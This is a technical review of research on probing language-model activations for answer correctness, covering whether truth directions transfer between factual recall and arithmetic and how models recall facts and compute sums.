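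A model can represent whether to refuse a question separately from whether its answer is wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a direction that separates questions the model answered correctly from questions that have no answer. Answerable questions that the model got wrong fell mostly on the same side as the correct ones. The direction separated these wrong answers from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but separated them from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

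The trivia direction also gave high scores to some wrong answers about famous people. One of Mistral 7B's top-scoring errors gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, which would explain such errors. In their account, errors that draw on real associations with the subject look much like correct answers, and only errors without such associations stand out.

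### Word problems without written working

The GSM8K prompt asked for a boxed integer and gave three solved examples, each showing only the question and the final number. In one of them, Mark plants ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together. The example gives only the total, 35. To reach it, a model has to calculate that there are 18 purple flowers, 28 yellow and purple ones together, and 7 green ones.

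The prompt didn't forbid written working, but the examples discouraged it, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) let models write long solutions to the same kind of problem. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved 69% on a single attempt, although it is much smaller than any of the six. The low AUROCs therefore measure how well the trivia direction predicts success at multi-step problems when models write little or no working. They don't show whether it would predict success when models write out their reasoning, as they usually do.

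The result for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, also depends on the layer. The direction worked best on trivia questions at layer 76 of 80, where it scored 0.50 on word problems and 0.84 on sums. At layer 32, it scored 0.63 and 0.98, so the score at layer 76 doesn't show that the direction is unrelated to success on word problems throughout the model. Choosing a layer by its test results inflates the scores, but even with layers chosen this way, no model scored above 0.68 on word problems.

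### Are factual and arithmetic correctness separate?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may be distinct, each with its own direction. The results on sums are evidence against dividing correctness this way, because in all six models the trivia direction ranked sums more accurately than questions about birth years, which are much closer to trivia.

The sums may be an easy test, though, because they mix addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose a model gets 95% of additions and subtractions right but only 20% of multiplications, with equal numbers of each operation. A score that only recognises the word "times" would then have an AUROC of about 0.90, which is higher than the trivia direction reached in any model at the layer chosen on trivia. Separate results for each operation would show whether the direction does more than detect multiplication,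 but the paper doesn't report them. The text-based predictor's poor performance doesn't rule this out, because the predictor was trained only on trivia and couldn't have learned from it that multiplication is hard.

There is a more general reason to suspect that difficulty plays a large part. If a model attempts the same question ten times and succeeds six times, its activations at the end of the question are the same each time, so a probe at that point can estimate the chance of success but can't distinguish the six correct attempts from the four wrong ones. The estimate can still be very informative for a recalled fact, because the model has usually either stored the fact or not. But a long calculation can also fail because of a mistake the model makes after that point.

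Even so, difficulty can't fully explain why the trivia direction fails on word problems. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on GSM8K itself, it classified new problems with 65% to 67% accuracy in every model, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. (These appear to be balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to right and wrong answers, since models with such different success rates would otherwise be unlikely to all score 50%.) Both directions used the same kind of activations from the same model, so those activations contained some information about success on word problems that the trivia direction missed.

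One possible explanation is that a word problem supplies its own facts. A model can fail a trivia question because it lacks a single fact, but it needs no outside knowledge about Mark's garden. If the trivia direction mostly tracks whether the relevant knowledge is available, as the work of Cheang and colleagues would suggest, it should predict about the same chance of success for nearly all word problems. The scores of almost exactly 50% fit this explanation, because the cut-off learned on trivia would produce them if it put nearly every word problem on the same side.

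A probe can also rank answers well but classify them poorly because its cut-off is badly placed. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on sums but an accuracy of only 52%. Anyone using such a probe on a new kind of question would need some labelled examples of that kind to set the cut-off.

### Probes trained on mathematics

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics. They too read the activations after the question and before the answer, but they let the models write out full solutions. The problem sets included GSM8K, the harder MATH, and problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the more difficult AIME.

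They use Spearman's rank correlation to score probes that predict how often a model will succeed over repeated attempts, and AUROC to score probes that predict whether one particular result will be right. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.64 on AMC problems. Some of their results, including those on transfer, are not labeled with a metric, but the values match AUROCs given elsewhere in the paper. The AUROCs below are for predicting whether the most common of five answers will be correct. The last three rows are for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning.

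| Model | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Success on mathematics is therefore predictable in advance to a useful degree, and the problem's wording explains only part of this. For the two Qwen models, a predictor based on the words in the problem scored 0.76 to 0.77 on MATH but only 0.57 to 0.58 on GSM8K. The probes also predicted the models' failures better than a measure of how hard human students found the same problems, so any difficulty they detect is partly specific to the model.

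Averaged over the three sets, the AUROC for gpt-oss-20b falls from 0.78 with low reasoning to 0.64 with high reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. However, most of the fall comes from AIME, where the model with high reasoning failed only 2 of the 30 problems, so its AUROC of 0.38 depends on how the probe ranked those two failures. Without AIME, the average drops only from 0.81 to 0.77. The AMC set, with almost 3,000 test problems, supports their interpretation better, because the AUROC there fell from 0.79 to 0.69. We would expect such a fall if more of the outcome depends on what the model does after reading the question.

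Both papers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.78, while the trivia direction scored 0.60. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute their stronger results to supervised training and describe the earlier directions as unsupervised, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used labels for right and wrong answers. The two experiments differ in training material, type of probe and whether the models wrote out their working, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one of these.

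Together, the two papers show that a model can contain a signal that isn't shared between tasks. If a probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics, that is weak evidence that the model has no usable information about how likely it is to solve a problem correctly.

Transfer can also vary within mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.79 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on MATH. In gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning, the corresponding scores were 0.54 and 0.85. Probes trained on MATH generally transferred better to GSM8K than the other way round, perhaps because MATH is more varied and the models fail it more often. A simple division between facts and arithmetic would not predict these differences. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test their mathematics probes on trivia or programming, so we don't know how far the signal extends beyond mathematics.

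### Reading the model after it answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by reading activations during and after the answer. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets and let the models answer freely. Their probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

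Their results also let us compare probing before and after the answer. The table gives AUROCs for trivia and for a set of mathematical problems. The last column shows the best of several scores based on output probabilities (those the model gave to the tokens it wrote).

| Task and model | Probe at end of question | Probe at answer | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
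| Trivia, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Trivia, Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Trivia, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Measuring the signal after the model's answer, instead of right after the question, raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 on trivia and by 0.13 to 0.23 on mathematics. This supports the idea that much of what decides whether a calculation succeeds isn't yet in the activations when the model has only read the question, whereas a model recalling a fact has less to compute after that point.

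Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as three sets of factual questions answered from memory, or tasks that call for common sense. Between other tasks, they rarely did better than output probabilities, which need no training. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals instead of a universal one.

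Orgad and colleagues measured transfer by the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so no score could fall below 0.5 and a probe that ranked every answer backwards would get a perfect score. Transfer was mostly poor even by this generous measure, which makes the finding more convincing. One exception to the pattern, which they don't explain, is that trivia probes transferred to mathematics better than mathematics probes did to trivia. This suggests that timing may partly explain why the trivia direction failed on GSM8K, since Orgad and colleagues' probes had access to the answer and any working before it.

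### Do activations add anything to the model's own output?

A developer would have little reason to use a probe if the output probabilities already contained the same information. In the experiments of Orgad and colleagues, the probe had no real advantage over the output probabilities on trivia in two of the four models, but on mathematics it was ahead in all four, by 0.06 to 0.18. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because only the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question.

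Results depend heavily on the choice of output measure. For Mistral-7B on mathematics, the output measures that Orgad and colleagues tested scored between 0.39 and 0.84. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compare one such measure with a direction in the model's activations. They learn the direction from the right and wrong options of fifty multiple-choice questions, then use it to answer new ones. On school science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B was 80% accurate with this method, compared with 48% when the probability of each option's text was scored separately. A stronger output measure, such as showing the model all the options together and comparing the probabilities of their letters, might narrow the gap.

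The advantage did not carry over to free-form answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model answer a set of TriviaQA questions five times each, then used the direction learned on science questions to pick one answer per question. The chosen answers were 35.3% accurate, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. They attribute this to the difference in format between short multiple-choice options and longer generated responses.

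Other recent measurements suggest smaller gains from using activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds activations to a predictor that already uses information from the output. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. The gain was at most 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, though the original predictor was already nearly perfect there. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares activations with features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Activations predicted correctness better by about 3 percentage points at most, which is within the noise. The paper argues that a model has to represent whether it will refuse, because the model itself determines that, but needn't represent whether its answer matches the world.

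Asking the model for its confidence takes even less effort, but the results are erratic. It worked very well for Llama 3.3 70B on sums and was close to useless for several of the smaller models. Stated confidence may also draw on different information than a probe does. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind a model's stated confidence.

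Activations seem most useful for comparing different answers to the same question, where question difficulty can't help. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. This improved accuracy on both trivia and mathematics, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little beyond question difficulty for comparisons across questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A probe that reads activations before the model starts to answer can't compare answers to the same question.

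## Is there one truth direction, several, or both?

If a probe trained on facts fails on calculations, that doesn't show that the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. Suppose a model's activations are two-dimensional, with true factual statements at (2, 0), false ones at (−2, 0), true sums at (0, 2) and false sums at (0, −2). The difference of means for facts points along (1, 0). Every sum scores 0 along that direction, so the fact probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on sums. The probe for sums, (0, 1), is at right angles to the fact probe and fails on facts in the same way. Yet the single direction (1, 1) separates true from false for both facts and sums.

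Yet the direction (1, 1) separates true from false for both kinds of statement. True facts and true sums score 2, and false ones score −2. A researcher who pooled the two datasets would find this direction, because the true points average (1, 1) and the false ones average (−1, −1). Failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out a direction that works for both.

The direction (1, 1) doesn't prove there is a shared signal either. It is the sum of two separate directions, and nothing in this model represents truth in general. Suppose the model also represents the truth of statements about chess, on a third axis. The probe trained on facts and sums is then (1, 1, 0), and it gives every chess statement a score of 0. A probe that reads a general signal should also work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on, so testing it on those is more informative.

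In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction that works for several tasks at once almost always exists. If seven tasks have truth directions d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>7</sub>, and none of these is a combination of the others, then some w satisfies w · d<sub>i</sub> = 1 for all seven. However, a shared direction separates true from false less strongly, relative to the noise, than each task's own direction does. With (1, 1) scaled to length 1, the gap between true and false facts is 2.83 instead of 4. For seven equally strong signals at right angles, the gap would be 38% of the gap from each task's own probe.

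### Three positions

Marks and Tegmark, like Bürger and colleagues, argue for a general truth direction, mainly because their probes transferred between topics and sentence forms. The wording of the statements doesn't seem to explain this transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words alone, using statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The classifier's accuracy was 50%, compared with 96% and 99% for Marks and Tegmark's probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models.

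Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue instead that each task has its own direction. Orgad and colleagues' finding of skill-specific signals fits this view. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right because some directions work for every kind of truth, while others work for only some kinds or a single one.

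A fact probe can transfer poorly to sums even when a general truth direction exists, as a different version of the example shows. In this version, true facts are at (2, 0, 1) and true sums are at (0, 2, 1), with the false ones at the opposite points. The third coordinate is a general truth signal, and the other two are specific to facts and sums. The fact probe points along (2, 0, 1), so it gives true sums a score of 1 and false sums a score of −1. But it puts twice as much weight on the first coordinate as on the third. The first coordinate carries no information about sums, and random variation in it can easily hide the difference between true and false sums.

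### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues had three small open models answer questions from seven datasets and trained a separate probe on each dataset to predict whether the answer was correct. Three of the datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one tests reading comprehension, and one contains biology questions. The other two are SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (word problems). The main results come from probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the end of the model's answer.

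Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed elsewhere. The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and below 0.5 for most other pairs. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for such values, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

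They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. These probes worked about as well as the ordinary ones, but probes for different tasks relied on different coordinates. The overlap was over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and under 15% for most pairs. This is weaker evidence for separate truth directions than it seems, because when two coordinates carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one of them, and small differences between datasets can decide which.

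In a two-dimensional map of the activations, points clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right or wrong. These clusters don't rule out a common truth direction. If every activation for a biology question shifts by the same amount, the cluster moves, but the gap between right and wrong answers stays the same.

The best evidence for separate directions comes from tests on tasks that training left out. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then combined the six other tasks' probes, using labelled answers from the target task to find the best weights. Even the best combination did worse than the target task's own probe. A more complex classifier, which could route each answer to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six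 datasets.

When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it worked about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. This looks like the (1, 1) case in a real model. They argue that adding the probes would have caused interference if their directions overlapped much. But adding also works when all the directions are the same, so the result is evidence for separate signals only when combined with the failures on left-out tasks.

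Their pooled probe did only slightly worse than the specialised probes, so a single linear probe can read correctness on both trivia and word problems if its training includes both. Their conclusion that a model's geometries of truth are "irreconcilable" is therefore too strong.

The failures also don't follow the distinction between recall and computation. The biology probe was isolated in much the same way as the mathematical ones, although many biology questions ask for a fact. Subject matter and answer format may matter as much as whether the model has to calculate.

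### Training on more varied material

An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results on kinds of task left out of training. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on three other kinds: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to about 70% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether each answer was correct.

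Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The best accuracy was 77%, for Mistral-7B with the difference of means.

Adding up separate signals can't fully explain this success, since the test tasks were not in the training data. But with 41 training datasets, a new task is likely to resemble an old one, and none of the eight test datasets is mathematical. Liu and colleagues also selected outputs from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in several layers and joined them into one long vector. Signals in different heads then occupy different coordinates, and a linear probe can add them. Probes on ordinary layer activations were at least 3 percentage points less accurate. The experiment shows that truth signals are widely readable, but it doesn't locate a single direction.

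*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between narrow and broad training. Probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, while joint training raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The five datasets cover question answering and fact checking, not arithmetic.

Narrow training can fail because a probe learns cues that happen to accompany correct answers, such as their length. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues by appending "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and training the probe to detect whether the added word correctly described the answer. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not infer the label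 from the answer or the word alone.

For a small Gemma model, a non-linear probe trained this way on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.74 on another question set, HaluEval, and 0.65 on PopQA, which includes obscure facts. The same type of probe trained conventionally scored 0.65 and 0.54, although it did slightly better on TriviaQA. Some failures of transfer therefore seem to come from how researchers train probes, not from how models represent truth.

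The new labels don't remove every shortcut. A non-linear probe can still use answer length by learning a rule such as "short answer with 'True', or long answer with 'False'", as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. They also read the two kinds of probe at different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between types of truth instead of between question sets. They used an AI model to write pairs of true and false claims of four types, and adapted the ethical examples from an existing dataset.

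| Type of truth | Example of a true or acceptable case |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on each type of claim had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own type and transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The AUROC would have been 0.5 in the two-dimensional example, so adding separate signals can't explain this result. The five types must share part of their signal, or at least some property that correlates with truth in all five datasets.

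The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying: giving in to a user's stated opinion and telling falsehoods to a user who expects them. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. The (1, 1) explanation is still possible for the lying datasets, because the pooled probe was trained on examples of each.

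The logical claims come closest to computation, but the published examples mostly require recognition. Models have been trained on many textbook statements of the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so they can recognise it without deriving anything. The same is true of the claim that the contrapositive of "If P then Q" is "If not Q, then not P". Judging "99 < 100" requires comparing two numbers, but no intermediate result. Some false versions also contain suspicious wording, such as "then a never equals c". Some of the roughly 1,200 claims in the set may require more inference than these, but Ying and colleagues didn't vary or measure the number of steps.

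Poulis and colleagues make the related point that Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth across tasks of similar difficulty. The good transfer to logical claims therefore doesn't conflict with the failures on counting and multi-step arithmetic. The best evidence of a shared signal for computed conclusions is still the transfer from one-step sums to facts.

### Why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead

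Many pairs of Ying and colleagues' probes were nearly at right angles by ordinary cosine similarity, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, but they estimate that the activations vary along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in the remaining dimensions with little effect on their scores.

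They therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights directions by how much the test data vary along them:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(a, b) = a<sup>T</sup>Σb / (√(a<sup>T</sup>Σa) × √(b<sup>T</sup>Σb))

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2), their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they seem to point in largely opposite directions. But if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or about 0.92. The two probes will then rank most of the test items in a similar order.

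Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted the AUROC after transfer with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation. Ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. Azizian and colleagues had found a still weaker relationship between ordinary cosine and loss of performance, with an R² of 0.35. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore poor evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task. But Azizian and colleagues observed their failed transfers directly, so the new measure doesn't change those results.

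The value of 0.98 is partly to be expected. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the same kind of data and separates true from false almost perfectly. Another probe whose scores correlate closely with it will usually separate them well too. This probably explains much of the relationship, though Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical account to future work.

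For the same reason, a developer can't use the measure to predict whether a probe will fail on a new task. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that task, and a developer who had that probe could use it instead. The measure also doesn't show whether a common direction exists. In the two-dimensional example with some independent noise on both axes, the fact and sum probes have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0, but the direction (1, 1) still works for both tasks.

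### Removing directions one at a time

To look for general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues developed a two-stage procedure called Stratified INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection. In the first stage, they trained a probe w on all domains together and removed its direction from every activation. With w scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (w · x)w

After this removal, every activation scored 0 along w. The researchers trained another probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. They then did the same for groups of domains that still shared a signal. In the second stage, they trained probes on single domains, using only the information left after these removals.

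The first general direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the domain, and was least accurate on logical claims. The next four, all at right angles to it and to one another, also worked well across the domains. The directions that Ying and colleagues extracted in the second stage were accurate on their own domain and mostly near chance on the others. (The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many shared directions they removed first, ranging from 4 to 22.)

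Finding several general directions is evidence against the simplest form of the (1, 1) explanation. In the two-dimensional example, removing (1, 1) leaves only the direction (1, −1). True facts score positively along it and true sums negatively, so no second direction works for both. But in a real model, each kind of truth may occupy several dimensions, which would allow several shared directions like (1, 1), all at right angles to each other. A probe trained on noisy data may also miss the exact direction and leave part of the same signal for the next probe to find. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not an ideal way to remove a concept completely.

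The specific directions have a different weakness. A direction that works only on logical claims could track something about logical truth, or it could track how the AI model wrote the false versions, for example by picking up on the word "never". Ying and colleagues list such artefacts among their limitations.

They also used LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label better than chance. After they erased the signal for one type of truth, new probes trained on the other types still performed perfectly on their own type. But these probes no longer transferred as widely, and which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. If all the types relied on the same direction, erasing it for one type would have destroyed the signal for all.

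Ying and colleagues summarised these results by fitting a model in which each truth signal belongs to some subset of the domains. Signals common to three to six domains received the largest share. They write that this "mathematically validates" their hypothesis, which goes too far, because the model is built on the assumption that erasing one domain's signal completely removes every signal that domain shares with others. A general signal that survived in part would therefore look like several partly shared ones. The erasure results make a single direction implausible, but they leave the exact pattern of sharing uncertain.

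### Steering with general and specific directions

To test whether a model uses these directions when it answers, Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along different truth directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

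Pushing along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5%. Pushing along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which decreases the ratio by about 7%. The effects were largest where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability and minimal where it gave the wrong answer a higher one, so steering adjusted the model's confidence but did little to correct its mistakes.

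The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. This could mean that the model doesn't use a general truth signal when it answers questions. It could also be a result of the direction's training data, which included the examples of models giving in to users. The direction specific to those examples hurt performance even more, so a general direction learned without them might have behaved differently.

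Marks and Tegmark's earlier interventions suggest that a truth direction can have a more general role. Adding a direction learned from statements about cities changed how a model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary. However, their model judged statements, while the model here chose between answers, and a direction could affect judgments without helping a model recall the right name. Both experiments relied on recalled knowledge, so neither shows whether a truth direction influences calculations.

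### What "one representation" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the different things researchers could mean when they say a model has one representation of truth. They could mean that one probe can read that representation in every case, that one mechanism produces it, or that the model uses the same signal for every topic.

The claim that a single probe can work across several tasks has the most support. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred across five types of truth, and Azizian and colleagues' pooled probe handled both facts and word problems. But this claim is also the easiest to satisfy, because some direction that works for a handful of known tasks almost always exists. A developer who wants to check conclusions that a model computes would find it more useful if a probe transferred to a kind of reasoning left out of its training. The findings on such transfer are mostly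 negative when a task requires intermediate results.

Successful transfer wouldn't establish a common mechanism either, since separate processes could produce results along the same direction. Even for factual questions, there is evidence against a single mechanism. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers, then blocked information from the key words of the question. The probe's prediction changed sharply in some cases. In others it barely changed, even when they deleted the question and showed the model only its answer. The cases that depended on the question tended to involve well-known subjects, and the model answered them more accurately.

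Luo and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the prediction flipped, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat. But on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a separate measure of how much the probe relied on the question also had two distinct peaks, which makes two sources of information more plausible than a gradual scale. A probe can combine both sources in a single score.

Evidence that the model uses a common signal is mixed for recalled facts and absent so far for computed conclusions. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction, its rate of false answers changed by 9.1 percentage points, which suggests that the direction affects what the model writes. They also found that erasing the relevant dimensions reduced detection to chance, but this shows only that the probe needs those dimensions. To test the claim for computed conclusions, researchers would have to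 steer a model along a direction learned from facts while it works out an answer, and see whether its result or its judgement of the result changes.

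## Where do the signals for recalled and computed answers come from inside the model?

A probe that works on both facts and sums may be detecting the products of two very different processes. Researchers have traced each process by blocking a connection or replacing an activation while the model runs, then measuring how much the answer changes. The relevant parts of each layer are its attention heads and its MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). The MLPs transform each token's vector separately.

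### Recalling a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They used only prompts that the models completed correctly and found that recall typically takes three steps.

The early layers first collect information about the subject at the last token of its name. The researchers converted the vector at that token into a list of the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half the words on these lists also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30%.

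Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads then use it to pick one attribute out of the subject's vector and copy it to the last token. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, but it ranked first in what the attention heads passed on.

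Models differ in where they hold factual associations. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models hold them more in attention than in MLPs.

Recall therefore leaves at least two things that a probe could read. The vector at the subject's name shows how much the model has associated with the subject, and the vector at the end of the prompt contains the answer it has recalled. Neither is a truth signal yet, because to judge a statement the model also has to compare the recalled answer with the one in the text.

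### Working out a sum

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers then build the answer. A linear probe could read the result reliably only at that token and only from layer 16 of 32 onward, which fits with truth signals for sums appearing late.

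About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Each neuron that the researchers could interpret becomes active for a simple pattern of numbers, and many of these neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others depend on a single operand, such as whether the first number is even.

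The model can do the subtraction without any single neuron carrying it out. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 160, and a third promotes numbers ending in 8. Each rule alone leaves many candidates, but only 158 fits all three, so the model answers 158.

To check that the model relies on such rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers.

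Computing a sum is partly like recalling a fact, because the model has memorised the rules it uses. Its MLPs apply these rules much as they look up facts, by matching a pattern and making the words that go with it more likely. The main difference is that the model starts from a particular name when it recalls a fact, whereas it computes a sum by combining rules that it also uses for thousands of other sums.

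A probe could use the amount of agreement between these rules as a sign of confidence. But when Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, they found only a small difference. The incorrect sums had slightly more relevant neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. An arithmetic error therefore doesn't leave an obvious difference for a probe to detect. Measuring that support also required knowing the right answer. On a new problem, a probe would have to use something else, such as the top candidate's lead over the runner-up, which can also be large when the top candidate is wrong.

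These findings cover only single operations on numbers up to 1,000, each of which is one token in Llama-3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process numbers digit by digit may work differently. Their experiments also don't show how a model stores one result while it calculates the next.

### Recognising a name

A model can detect whether a name is familiar before it recalls facts about it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones in two Gemma 2 models, and reproduced the result in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

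The models answered questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, and this held for all four types. The known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity direction was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

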